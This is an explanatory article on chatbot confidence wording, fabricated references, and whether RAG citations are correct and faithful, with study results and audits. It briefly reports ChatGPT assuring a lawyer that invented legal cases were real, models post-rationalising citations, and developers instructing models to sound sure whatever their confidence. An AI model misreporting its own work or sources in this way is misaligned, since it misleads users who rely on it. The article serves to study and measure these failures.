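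In the first experiment, 122 participants read the explanations that the models wrote by default. In the second, 179 participants read explanations in which the researchers had told the model to say it was "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", whatever its actual confidence. Participants' estimates were higher when the wording was more certain and when the explanation was longer. They had the most confidence in answers with long explanations, typically 64 to 115 words, less in those with short explanations of 24 to 34 words, and the least in those with a bare statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". The extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with bare statements.

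The researchers then simulated a model whose wording matched its confidence by keeping only the ratings from the second experiment where the two happened to match. For GPT-3.5, a match meant "not sure" for confidence up to 65%, "somewhat sure" up to 75% and "sure" above that.

| Model | ECE: model | ECE: readers, default wording | ECE: readers, matched wording | AUROC: model | AUROC: readers, default wording | AUROC: readers, matched wording |
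|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.69 |

With default wording, readers did little better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, although the models' internal signals separated them fairly well. Matched wording closed between a third and two-thirds of the gap between readers and those signals. The researchers chose the cut-off points that gave the best results on these same ratings, which inflates the figures. But for GPT-3.5, averaging over all the cut-offs they tried still gave better results (an AUROC of 0.65 and an ECE of 0.20) than default wording. Matched wording didn't make readers' own answers to the multiple-choice questions more accurate. They could see that an answer was doubtful, but most didn't know enough to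 give a better one.

Hedges can also change what people do, but how well they work depends on what triggers them. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reports a study of 210 people who judged messages about moves in a puzzle. They accepted 78.3% of wrong moves when the message was generic and 36.4% when it was hedged. In an exploratory version, where a cut-off on an uncertainty score triggered the hedge, people accepted 50.2% of wrong moves and showed no similar improvement in telling right moves from wrong ones.

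### Labels beside the answer

A chatbot's designers can also display confidence outside the text. To test this, Warren and colleagues showed 5,151 American adults one screenshot each of a chatbot's answer. The answer was about caring for a snake plant, a physics calculation or the dose of a blood-pressure drug, and it was either right or wrong. Some participants saw only the answer. Others also saw a high or low confidence label, a percentage (85% or 30%), source icons, or sources with a phrase such as "Plant experts agree".

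On a five-point scale, participants rated the answer's accuracy at 3.77 on average when the stated confidence was high and 3.62 when it was low. The averages were the same for right and wrong answers, respectively. Stated confidence therefore influenced readers about as much as correctness did, even though the researchers had assigned high and low confidence to right and wrong answers alike. Initial trust was highest with plain confidence labels and source icons and lowest with percentages, but the differences were small, and none of the three differed reliably from showing nothing.

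Once participants learned whether the answer was right, the type of label no longer had a detectable effect on trust, while correctness had a very large one. Labels can still be useful, because chatbot users seldom learn whether an answer is right. Trust fell more after high stated confidence (by 0.57 points on average, against 0.41 after low), perhaps partly because trust had started higher.

Readers also disagree about what "confidence" means. In interviews with eight chatbot users, Warren and colleagues heard it described as the chance that the answer is right, the share of the answer that is accurate, and how closely the answer follows its source. Several switched between meanings during the interview. One took high confidence to mean that the chatbot had checked the answer ("you double-checked, you verified") so that she wouldn't have to. ChatGPT's reply to Schwartz also suggested that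 it had checked.

### Reading "I'm quite sure"

Readers can infer little from the "quite" in "I'm quite sure", because models don't express degrees of confidence consistently across different kinds of questions. A hedge on one claim in a reply that is otherwise unhedged is more useful, since it suggests which claim to check first. The lack of a hedge is weaker evidence, because models often sound certain about answers that would change if they were asked again.

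When a model says "I'm quite sure", it means at best that the model would probably give the same answer again. For an obscure date or a legal citation, the model could repeat the same error every time, so the user still needs to look it up. The phrase may not mean even that much, because a developer can instruct a model to sound sure in every reply, as Steyvers and colleagues did in their experiment. A longer explanation after the phrase is no more reason to believe the answer unless it adds steps the reader can check.

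## References written from memory

A user who distrusts the wording of an answer may ask for its source. If the chatbot has no web search, the model has to write the reference from memory, and it can produce a flawless-looking reference to a work that does not exist. In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, which dates from 2001. GPT-4o answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning" and dated it to 2002. DeepSeek's model gave "Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning", from Harvard in 2005, and Meta's Llama gave "Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Playing Games", from MIT in 2007. All three titles are plausible for a specialist in machine learning theory, but none of the answers has the right title or year.

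Each part of a reference is easy to predict because references are common in training text. The model can generate a likely author, then a likely title for that author, then a likely journal for that title, even if no such paper exists. Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, found that many invented titles were mixtures of real ones. For example, "Privacy-Preserving Attribute-Based Access Control in Cloud Computing" could have come from one real title about grid computing and another about access control in the cloud.

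It is much harder for a model to predict which paper a particular claim came from. Thousands of documents may repeat a well-known finding without citing the paper that reported it, and the model's weights don't record which document the finding came from. A model can therefore state the finding correctly and still have to guess the paper.

A familiar name can make such a guess more likely. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, credited Andrej Karpathy with a paper he did not write. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025) found signals of recognition inside a model. By steering these signals, they made the model invent details about unknown entities that it would otherwise have declined to describe.

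### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved that a certain kind of model will inevitably make some false statements, even if its training text contains no errors. Their argument concerns *arbitrary* facts, which no rule can predict. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) gives the example of the year *The Shining* came out, 1977, which a model can learn only from text that states it. Facts about sums and inequalities are *systematic*, because a model that has learned the rules can work out cases it has never seen.

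Kalai and Vempala's example is a post about who ate what for lunch, and where. Suppose the training text contains a million such posts, and half of them describe a lunch that no other post mentions. If you remove one post at random, there is a 50% chance that none of the remaining posts mention its lunch. A new post from the same source should therefore describe an unseen lunch about half the time. Statisticians call this the Good–Turing estimate, which uses the share of observations that appear exactly once to estimate the chance that the next one will be new.

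Now suppose the model is calibrated. In this proof, calibration concerns the text a model generates rather than the confidence it states. Pieces of information that the model generates with a given probability must have the same probability, on average, in real text. Half of new posts describe unseen lunches, so a calibrated model must also describe unseen lunches about half the time. But it can't distinguish the unseen lunches that took place from the vastly greater number that didn't, so nearly all of its posts about unseen lunches will be false.

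For a training set of *n* documents, the simplest version of the result holds with a probability of at least 99%:

share of false statements ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (facts / possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

With a million posts, the last term is 0.007, and the term before it is negligible if there are a billion possible false posts for every true one. A perfectly calibrated model would then generate false posts at least 49.3% of the time. With a miscalibration of 0.2, the minimum would be 29.3%. A model that only repeated its training posts would make no false statements, but it would be badly miscalibrated, because half of real posts describe lunches that aren't in the training data and the model would never generate those posts.

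The proof assumes that the model generates text without a prompt, and that the documents are independent samples from an unchanging world, each with at most one arbitrary fact and no falsehoods. Several of these simplifications make the model's task easier. The proof depends more heavily on the assumptions that falsehoods greatly outnumber facts and that, after training, every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. Kalai and Vempala also prove versions that allow limited differences in likelihood. If people ate the same lunch every day, for example, unseen statements about their lunches would not be equally likely, and a model could learn their habits and make fewer errors. They also acknowledge that documents with several facts might reduce the error rate.

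Kalai and colleagues later extended the argument to models that answer prompts and can reply "I don't know". By their estimate, if 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training text, a pretrained model should give false answers on at least 20% of birthdays. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, found that giving up calibration doesn't avoid the problem. Under the two main assumptions, a model that produces statements outside its training text will almost certainly produce falsehoods, whether or not it is calibrated.

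Kalai and Vempala's result is narrower than their paper's title suggests. They write that it does not mean hallucination is inevitable, because post-training can reduce hallucination while making the model less well calibrated. They also say that the result does not explain invented references. A published paper usually appears many times, in other papers' reference lists, in indexes and on its authors' web pages, so few references should appear only once. Kalai and Vempala suggest that models may instead lack the capacity to store so many references along with everything else they learn.

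Their point applies to whether a paper exists. A user who asks "What is your source?" wants to know which paper supports a particular claim, and that link may appear once in the training text or not at all, even if the paper's title appears hundreds of times. The proof may therefore apply more to this question than to titles alone, though nobody has measured how often such links appear.

### Twenty-six models and 69 passages

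Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, tested how often models produce a real reference for a given passage. They took 69 passages from published biomedical papers and replaced one reference in each with a placeholder. The researchers had found 50 of the removed references to be fabricated, and the other 19 were real. They asked 26 models from eight developers, released between March 2023 and May 2026, to supply the missing reference's title, authors, journal, year and either a PubMed number or a DOI, a permanent code that leads to the paper. None of the models could search the web.

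The researchers looked up every title in four bibliographic indexes, including PubMed and Google Scholar, and checked near-matches by hand. They sorted the 24,518 responses into four groups.

| Response | Share |
|---|---|
| Fabricated: no index listed a paper with that title | 55.4% |
| Real paper, with an identifier that led to it | 30.9% |
| Real paper, but no identifier that led to it | 12.0% |
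| Model declined to give a reference | 1.7% |

References with a working identifier could still contain other errors. In the second group, the journal was correct in 97.1% of references and the year in 95.8%, but the author list was correct in only 51.7%. No field had an error in 48.3% of the group, or 14.9% of all responses. In the third group, some identifiers led to unrelated papers. One model gave the exact title of a study of fat tissue and the heart, but the PubMed number of a paper on orthodontics.

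Most of the wrong author lists began with the correct first author and continued with invented coauthors. Topaz and colleagues did not investigate the cause, but it may be the way people cite papers. Writers often shorten a reference to the first author, "et al." and the year, so training text repeats those details far more often than the full list of names. A model asked for every author may therefore get the first one right and fill in the rest with other researchers from the same field. Users may find this error hard to notice because the first author, the name they are most likely to recognise, is correct.

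Identifying a real paper and describing it correctly turned out to be different abilities. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified real papers about equally often, but Opus was much better at naming their authors.

| Model | Real paper with working identifier | Authors correct, among those papers | Correct in every field, among all responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.6% | 78.7% | 54.6% |
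| GPT-5.5 | 75.8% | 68.4% | 48.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.6% | 28.7% | 19.9% |
| All 26 models | 30.9% | 51.7% | 14.9% |

Opus 4.6 did best, at 54.6%. At the other extreme, Ministral 3B, a very small model, fabricated 98.4% of its references and produced none with a working identifier. Within each developer's range, the smallest model produced the fewest references with working identifiers.

Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate, 10.2% of all responses, partly because it declined 52.1% of requests. It answered the other 47.9%, and 21.3% of those answers were fabricated (10.2/47.9). Claude Sonnet 4.5 fabricated 13.0% of its responses and declined less than 3% of requests, so roughly 13% of its answers were fabricated. A reference from Opus 4.8 was therefore more likely to be fake than one from Sonnet 4.5, but a user who sent both models the same 1,000 requests would get fewer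 fakes from Opus 4.8 (102 against 130). When Opus 4.8 declined, it explained that it could not supply reliable bibliographic information, which is more useful than an invented paper.

The five models released in 2026 did better than the full set, but they still fabricated 35.3% of their references and got every field right in only 31.8%. Wholly invented references have not yet disappeared from the output of models without web search, although Bienz and colleagues had predicted that they probably would as models improved. They based this prediction on having tried and failed to make ChatGPT 5 produce one.

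These rates may not apply to ordinary requests. Nearly three-quarters of the passages had been published with a fabricated reference, and a real paper may be harder to find for those. The titles the models gave bore little resemblance to the published fabrications, so the models did not simply repeat them. The prompts also asked for every bibliographic detail, which gives a model more chances to make a mistake than a casual request for a source.

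### How the rate depends on the request

Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, checked 69,557 citations from ten models, mostly small and mid-range ones, in four academic fields. Naser scored each citation by how closely it matched a database record and counted those below a threshold as hallucinated. The reported hallucination rates ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. These rates probably overstate how often the models invented citations, because 58.3% of the citations counted as hallucinated narrowly missed the threshold and were probably real. With a looser threshold, the rates ranged from 9.3% to 23.8%.

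By the strict threshold, the models hallucinated 74.1% of citations when asked for recent papers and 55.0% when asked for foundational ones. Both rates exceed the overall rate of 42%, apparently because the total also includes prompts that gave the models a list of papers to choose from. Across fields, the rate ranged from 26.6% in artificial intelligence and language processing to 50.1% in structural engineering, which publishes mainly in subscription journals.

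This pattern suggests that models invent more references where their training text contains fewer real ones. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) found a similar gap even in models with web search. The models' accuracy on bibliographic details was 27.7 percentage points lower for recent papers than for popular ones.

Naser's control prompts told the models not to cite anything, and the models invented no citations in 3,030 responses. This shows only that they followed the instruction. It doesn't support Naser's conclusion that models invent citations only when asked to cite.

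### Fake references in published papers

Authors who use language models can catch invented references before they publish. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates how many they miss, based on an audit of 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. The papers came from arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, which host preprints (papers posted before peer review), and from PubMed Central, a collection of published biomedical papers.

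A genuine reference can fail to match any database because of a formatting error or a gap in the records. The researchers therefore used the share of unmatched references from before language models were widely used as a baseline, and treated any later excess as hallucinated. By August 2025, the excess was 0.21% of references in bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% in arXiv and 1.91% in SSRN, which covers social science and law. Assuming the trend continued to the end of the year, they estimate that 146,932 hallucinated citations entered the four collections in 2025.

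The method produces a total but can't identify individual fake references. It also can't prove that language models caused the excess, but the timing fits, and the rate was higher in arXiv papers whose abstracts showed more signs of AI-assisted writing. These rates are far below those in Topaz and colleagues' test, as expected, because authors find many references themselves and remove some of the fakes.

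The fake references were spread thinly over many papers, which makes them easy to overlook. Zhao and colleagues found the published versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references, and 85.3% of the hallucinated references were still there. Some now have entries in Google Scholar, because it lists cited works even when it has no other record of them. A user who checks a reference therefore needs to find the paper itself, since a search result may come only from someone else's fake citation.

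### Whether questioning the model exposes a fake

The most direct test is to ask the model whether the reference exists. Schwartz did this in *Mata v. Avianca*, and ChatGPT answered that cases it had fabricated were real. Agrawal and colleagues tested whether asking such questions systematically works better. They had each of six models, including GPT-4, ChatGPT and Meta's Llama 2, generate 1,000 titles on computer science topics, then searched the web for each exact title. They found no match for 46.8% of GPT-4's titles and 59.6% of ChatGPT's, and counted these as invented.

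The researchers then asked each model about its own titles in two ways. In the direct method, they asked ten times whether the work existed and used the share of "yes" replies as a score. They tried three wordings, from a plain question to one that listed other titles for comparison. In the indirect method, they asked in three separate sessions who the authors were, then had the model estimate how much the lists of names overlapped. They took the idea from detectives, who interview witnesses separately and compare their accounts. For "Communication Complexity and Applications: A Survey", the model named Ran Gelles, Ankur Moitra and Amit Sahai in one session, and Anup Rao and Amir Yehudayoff in another. Such disagreement suggests that the model is making up the authors and probably the title too.

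For GPT-4, the two methods worked about equally well, with an AUROC of 0.887 for the best direct question and 0.878 for the author questions. For ChatGPT and the largest Llama 2 model, the author questions worked better than any of the direct ones. Combining both methods gave the best results for every model, but neither method was effective for the smaller Llama models.

Asking "Does this reference exist?" can be useful. When the researchers asked GPT-4 repeatedly and counted its answers, the counts separated real titles from fake ones well. A single "yes" is less informative because it doesn't show whether the model would reply "yes" every time or only six times in ten.

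Asking the model who wrote a reference fails to expose a fake when the title strongly suggests a real author. GPT-4 invented a book called *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making* and, in all three sessions, attributed it to Hillier and Lieberman, who wrote the real book *Introduction to Operations Research*. The method can also reject a real paper if the model has learned its title but not its authors.

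The second kind of failure could be common in some newer models. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified a real paper in Topaz and colleagues' test, it got the author list right only 28.7% of the time. If it invents different coauthors on each attempt, comparing full lists would make many real papers look fake. Comparing only first authors might avoid this, but neither study tested that.

Another way to check a reference is to repeat the original request. In Naser's audit, citations that a model gave in only one of three runs of the same prompt matched a real paper 28.6% of the time, compared with 88.9% for those it gave in at least two runs. Citations chosen from the supplied lists may have widened this gap, since they would tend to be both real and repeated. For a single reference, looking up the title is quicker and much more reliable than any of these methods.

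### What a fake reference means for the claim

A fabricated reference gives a claim no support, but it doesn't show that the claim is false, and it is little evidence that no real source exists. Nineteen of Topaz and colleagues' passages cited a real paper when they were published. Ministral 3B fabricated nearly all of its references, so it must have invented papers for some of those passages too.

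An invented reference may be a weak warning that the claim it supports is also wrong. Models seem to invent more references on topics that their training text covers thinly, and they are also more likely to get the facts wrong there. If a model can't produce a real paper for a claim about an obscure drug interaction, the user has some reason to doubt the claim as well as the reference. The same failure is weaker evidence against a textbook fact, which the model could have learned from thousands of pages that cite nothing.

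A reference matters much more when the source is part of the claim. "Aspirin thins the blood" can be true whatever paper the model cites for it, but "A 2019 trial found that aspirin halved the risk" is false if the trial does not exist. Claims about legal precedents likewise depend on the cited case being real.

A real reference does not prove that a claim is true either. Agrawal and colleagues distinguish text that is *grounded*, or has a basis in the training data, from text that is correct. The belief that people use only 10% of their brains is grounded, because many documents repeat it, but it is false. A real paper may also say something different from the claim beside it. Topaz and colleagues did not check for this problem, which Zhao and colleagues consider more common than invented titles and harder to detect. A user who finds the paper still has to read it to learn whether it supports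 the claim.

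## Citations attached to retrieved pages

A chatbot with web search can find a page and link to it instead of writing a reference from memory. Most of these links lead to real pages, but a page may not support the claim beside its link, or the chatbot may not have used the page to produce the answer.

### From search query to link

Suppose a user asks for the capital of Germany. In a common design, called retrieval-augmented generation, the system produces a cited answer in four steps:

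1. The model writes a search query, or the software uses the question as the query.
2. The software runs the search and adds passages from the results to the conversation, each with a number.
3. The model generates an answer from the whole conversation and puts the number of a passage after each claim.
4. The software turns each number into a link.

The model predicts the passage number the way it predicts any other token. Nothing in the third step ensures that the cited passage is the one that influenced the claim.

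The link can fail because the page has gone offline since the search engine recorded it, or because the address never existed. Some models write out the whole address instead of a passage number, and they can invent an address just as they invent references when they can't search.

Even when the link works, the page may cover the right topic without supporting the claim. For example, the model may have changed a figure or merged facts from two pages.

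Finally, a page may support the claim even though the model didn't use it. The model may produce "Berlin" from its weights and then attach a passage that agrees. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls this *post-rationalisation*. Some systems are designed to work this way, writing the answer first and then looking for supporting pages.

### Correctness and faithfulness

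A citation is *correct* if the cited page supports the claim. Wallat and colleagues call it *faithful* if the model also retrieved that page and made the claim partly because of it.

| Passage cited for "The capital of Germany is Berlin" | Where the model got "Berlin" | Correct? | Faithful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The one about the capital | The passage | Yes | Yes |
| The one about the capital | Its weights | Yes | No |
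| The one about night-life | Its weights | No | No |

When a model answers that Germany's capital is Berlin and cites a retrieved passage, the user can't tell from the answer and link whether "Berlin" came from the passage or from the model's training. A researcher could check by editing the passage to name Bonn and running the model again. A model that relied on the passage should now answer "Bonn" or use other evidence. If it still answers "Berlin" and cites the edited passage, it isn't using the passage's content.

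### Citations that follow planted words

Wallat and colleagues ran a related test on the premise that irrelevant text shouldn't attract a citation. They used Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere had trained to give cited answers. It answered questions from a set of 1,444 real user questions, with five Wikipedia passages for each. They then took a short phrase from an answer, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of a different passage, and ran the model again.

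When researchers planted the phrase in a passage the model had judged relevant but not cited, the model cited that passage for the phrase 57% of the time. The rate was 55% for passages it had already cited for something else and 12% for passages chosen at random.

According to the paper's abstract, "up to 57% of the citations" lack faithfulness. This figure is the highest rate at which the model cited a passage that the researchers had altered to attract a citation, counting only the runs in which the original phrase appeared again (63% to 70% of them). It doesn't show that 57% of the model's ordinary citations are unfaithful. The experiment covered only one model and had no comparison runs without the planted phrase.

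Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, added that comparison. They used a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, and about 500 questions from each of four sets. The model had to end every sentence with exactly one citation. They copied four consecutive words from a sentence into a passage that the model hadn't cited for it, then measured

attributable rate = P(model cites the passage | words planted) − P(model cites the passage | no words planted)

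In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. The researchers then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but now cited that summary, although the article about Ledger was still in the prompt.

The table shows how often this happened when they planted the words in a retrieved passage that the answer had not cited.

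| Question set | Claims tested | Citations that moved to the planted words | Attributable rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (Wikipedia) | 371 | 52 | 14.0% |
| QAMPARI (Wikipedia) | 319 | 29 | 9.1% |
| HAGRID (Wikipedia) | 433 | 64 | 14.8% |
| RAGTruth (other web pages) | 864 | 25 | 2.9% |

The comparison made no difference to these figures, because removing the planted words restores the original prompt, and the model then repeats its original answer. The comparison mattered a lot for passages that the model had already cited for another sentence. The researchers picked those passages because the model had cited them, so without the planted words the citation rate was 100%. After planting, the rate was 79% to 90% if any citation of the passage counted, which would look like widespread post-rationalisation without the comparison.

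Khan and Bhuyan conclude that roughly one citation in seven is unfaithful on Wikipedia questions. Like the earlier 57%, this figure measures how often citations moved to planted words, not how often citations are unfaithful in ordinary use. The test would miss a model that answered from memory and left its original citation in place. It could also exaggerate the problem, because the planted words are in the passage and the prompt told the model to answer only from the passages. The researchers acknowledge this second possibility and haven't checked the cases by hand. Their rates are well below those for Command R+, but the model, the choice of planted words and the counting method all differed, so the gap has no single clear explanation.

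They also tested three search agents (Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search) that other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model, using reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers. None was measurably more faithful than the original model. The only statistically reliable difference was that R-Search did worse on RAGTruth, at 5.9% against 2.9%. The lack of improvement makes sense, since an agent earns the same reward whichever passage it cites. The experiment would probably have detected a change of seven points or more, but not a small one. It also gave every model the same five passages and switched off the agents' searching, so the agents may behave differently when they choose what to retrieve.

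### How a model decides to cite

In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) looked inside Llama-3.1-8B for what causes it to cite a document. In one prompt, they included the sentence "Kampala is the capital of Uganda" and asked for Uganda's capital. In a second, they replaced that sentence with an irrelevant one of the same form. In both, they told the model to cite the document only if it was relevant. They then copied activations from one run into the other and measured whether the model became more likely to open a citation bracket or to end the sentence.

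No single part of the model controlled the decision to cite, but one early signal appeared at the word "Uganda" in the question. The question was the same in both runs, yet the activations at that word differed depending on whether the document had mentioned Uganda. Swapping those activations between runs was enough to restore or disrupt the citation. A faithful citation should depend on how the model arrived at its answer, but the activations at the answer, "Kampala", were not among the strongest influences. The model seems to cite largely because the document and the question name the same thing, so a model like this could easily cite the passage about Berlin's night-life.

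When the researchers strengthened the parts they had identified, the model supplied more than 90% of the citations it had previously left out on simple questions. On questions that required several documents, strengthening those parts raised the share of answers citing exactly the right documents from 0.1% to only 2.4%.

This evidence comes from one small model and one-sentence documents. The relevant and irrelevant sentences differed in whether they named the subject of the question, so matching names was bound to be a useful cue. A harder test would use a document that mentions Uganda but not its capital. The researchers also didn't trace how the model produced the answer, so they can't show that the answer and the citation come from separate processes.

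### Audits of cited reports

An outsider can check whether a citation's link opens and whether the page supports the claim, but usually can't tell whether the citation is faithful. Liu, Zhang and Liang checked citations from AI search engines in 2023 and found that they fully supported only 51.5% of sentences. More recent audits focus on *deep research agents*, which run many searches and write a long report.

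In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) audited reports from 14 models. For each cited claim, they tested whether the link worked, then had a language model judge whether the page was on topic and whether it supported the claim. The table shows eight of the models.

| Model | Link works | Page is on topic | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
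| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| OSS-120B | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

Almost every link from GPT-5.4 opened a relevant page, but fewer than half of the pages supported the claim they were cited for. This last measure is citation correctness, although the paper calls it factual accuracy. A true claim fails if the cited page doesn't mention it, and a false one passes if the page makes the same mistake.

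Some of the failures may come from the method. The researchers treated a citation at the end of a passage as covering all the uncited sentences before it, though it may not have applied to all of them. They also relied on the judging model's verdicts after checking 50 to 100 of them by hand. Models newer than those tested may do better.

More searching made the citations less accurate. When the researchers raised the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of citations that supported their claims fell from 78.6% to 16.7% for GPT-5.4 and from 80.0% to 57.9% for Claude Opus 4.6. The links still worked and the pages were on topic. The researchers suspect that models mix up facts when combining many pages. Another possibility is that longer research produces more sentences that draw on several pages, so that no single page supports the whole sentence.

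*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested ten older systems from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic and found that between 5.4% and 18.5% of the web addresses they cited didn't open, depending on the system. The researchers then looked for each dead address in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, where a copy would show that the page had once existed. They counted addresses with no archived copy as invented, which gave rates from 3.0% to 13.3%.

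In that test, Google's deep research agent, based on Gemini 2.5 Pro, had the highest rate of invented addresses, 13.3%. Of the addresses OpenAI's deep research agent gave, 10.1% were dead but only 3.5% were invented, so most of its dead links had worked at some point. For four of OpenAI's ordinary search models, none of the dead addresses had an archived copy, which suggests that the models made them up instead of copying them from search results. The researchers describe their figures as lower bounds, but the archive is incomplete, and a real page that it never saved would count as invented.

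Dead and invented addresses are fairly easy to fix, because software can test them. Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool that checks whether an address works and had them correct their own citations. Before that, between 4.9% and 16.0% of the addresses were dead. Afterwards, fewer than 3% of each model's addresses were confirmed dead or probably invented. The tool couldn't classify another 10% to 20%, though most of those sampled were either live or blocking automated visitors. A much smaller model, GPT-5 nano, used the tool but kept proposing addresses that the tool had already rejected. Checking addresses also doesn't solve the larger problem reported in *Cited but Not Verified*, that working links often lead to pages that don't support the claim.

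When told to cite their sources, the six models in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) gave at least one link in 85% to 98% of their replies, but the models that cited more often weren't consistently more accurate.

### What the reader gains by opening the page

A correct citation is useful to a reader who opens it, even if it is unfaithful. If the page is reliable and states that Berlin is the capital of Germany, the reader has a good reason to believe it, wherever the model got the answer. The reader can also see who wrote the page, when, and with what qualifications.

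Faithfulness matters more when the reader wants to know how the model reached its answer. A model that already has an answer may cite the one page that supports it and leave out three that contradict it. The citation would be correct, but a reader who opened only that page would be misled about the evidence.

A citation gives readers almost nothing unless they open the page. The search may have improved the answer, but readers can't tell that from the link, because unsupported claims come with working links too. Readers don't open most links. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) found that users clicked on a source cited in an AI Overview, Google's generated summary, in just 1% of visits to result pages that had one. In a user study of chatbots, *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), engagement with references was highest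 for ChatGPT, where people hovered over about 22% of them and clicked on about 12%. Satisfaction was high even for systems whose references were less accurate.

*Determinants of Verification Behavior in Generative Search* (Knor, Reiss and colleagues, 2026) found that prompts to verify an answer didn't make people more likely to check it, and that highly credible sources made them less likely to. People checked more when they already doubted the answer.

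Liao and Sundar, in *Chat but Verify*, tested what happens when people do check. They told 477 participants they were trying out a new AI health assistant, which then gave each of them false information. One false claim was that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. The assistant was either more or less conversational, and participants found the false information more credible from the more conversational version.

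The researchers also varied the verification tools. Each group saw a small icon warning of possible errors, a verification button they had to click to continue, a button they could ignore, or nothing. Trust fell only among people who clicked a button, according to Penn State University's account of the study, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026). Nearly half of the participants who could ignore the button clicked it.

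People who chose to click may have been more doubtful to begin with, as Knor's results suggest, so the optional button alone can't show that checking lowered their trust. The compulsory button avoids that problem. Both buttons offered to confirm whether evidence backed the reply, whereas someone who opens a link has to find the relevant passage and judge it. Because the assistant was always wrong, the experiment can't show whether checking helps people tell true answers from false ones or just makes them more suspicious of every answer.

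### Asking for a source when the model can search

If a model answers from its weights and searches only when the user asks "What is your source?", it finds any page after giving the answer, so by definition that page isn't a faithful citation for the answer. It would be more accurate for the model to say that the page matches its answer, if it does.

The request can still improve the answer, because the search results are new evidence. If they contradict the answer, the model may correct it, though mainly when they contain the right answer, as in Tran's tests. If the model searches for its own answer instead of the original question, the results tend to repeat that answer whether or not it is right.

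## Checks that use more than the model's word

Asking a model how confident it is takes only one reply and needs no special access. Other checks use the model's answers on other attempts, its token probabilities, its past record, or evidence from outside the model.

| Check | What it needs | What it gives | Cost | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | The question and answer | A number or phrase | One reply, or part of one | Models that state nearly the same number every time |
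| Repeated sampling | The question, asked afresh | How far the answers agree | Several full answers | Errors the model repeats |
| Token probabilities | An interface that exposes them | A score for a single answer | Almost nothing extra | Long answers, and answers that follow reasoning |
| Recalibration | Past answers marked right or wrong | A corrected number | Marking, for each model and task | New tasks and new models |
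| Outside check | A program, database or document | Evidence about the claim | Seconds to days | Gaps in the records, or a check of the wrong thing |

### Asking the same question several times

If a model is guessing, its answer will often change from one attempt to the next. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) calls such arbitrary wrong answers *confabulations*. In its example, a model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes answers KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D. Each attempt has to start a new conversation so that the earlier answer isn't in the model's context.

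When the answer is a letter or a number, a program can simply count how many attempts agree. Sentences are harder to compare, since "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer in different words. Farquhar and colleagues therefore have a language model judge whether each of two answers implies the other, given the question. If both do, they go into the same group. The spread of answers over the groups is the *semantic entropy*:

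semantic entropy = −Σ p × ln p

Here *p* is the share of answers in a group. Suppose ten answers fall into three groups of 6, 3 and 1. The semantic entropy is

−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90

in units called nats. If all ten answers agree, it is 0, and if all ten differ, it is ln 10, or 2.30. It distinguishes cases that a simple count treats alike. With groups of 6, 1, 1, 1 and 1, the most common answer still has 60% of the attempts, but the entropy rises to 1.23. (A fuller version of the formula weights each answer by its token probabilities, but counting worked about as well.)

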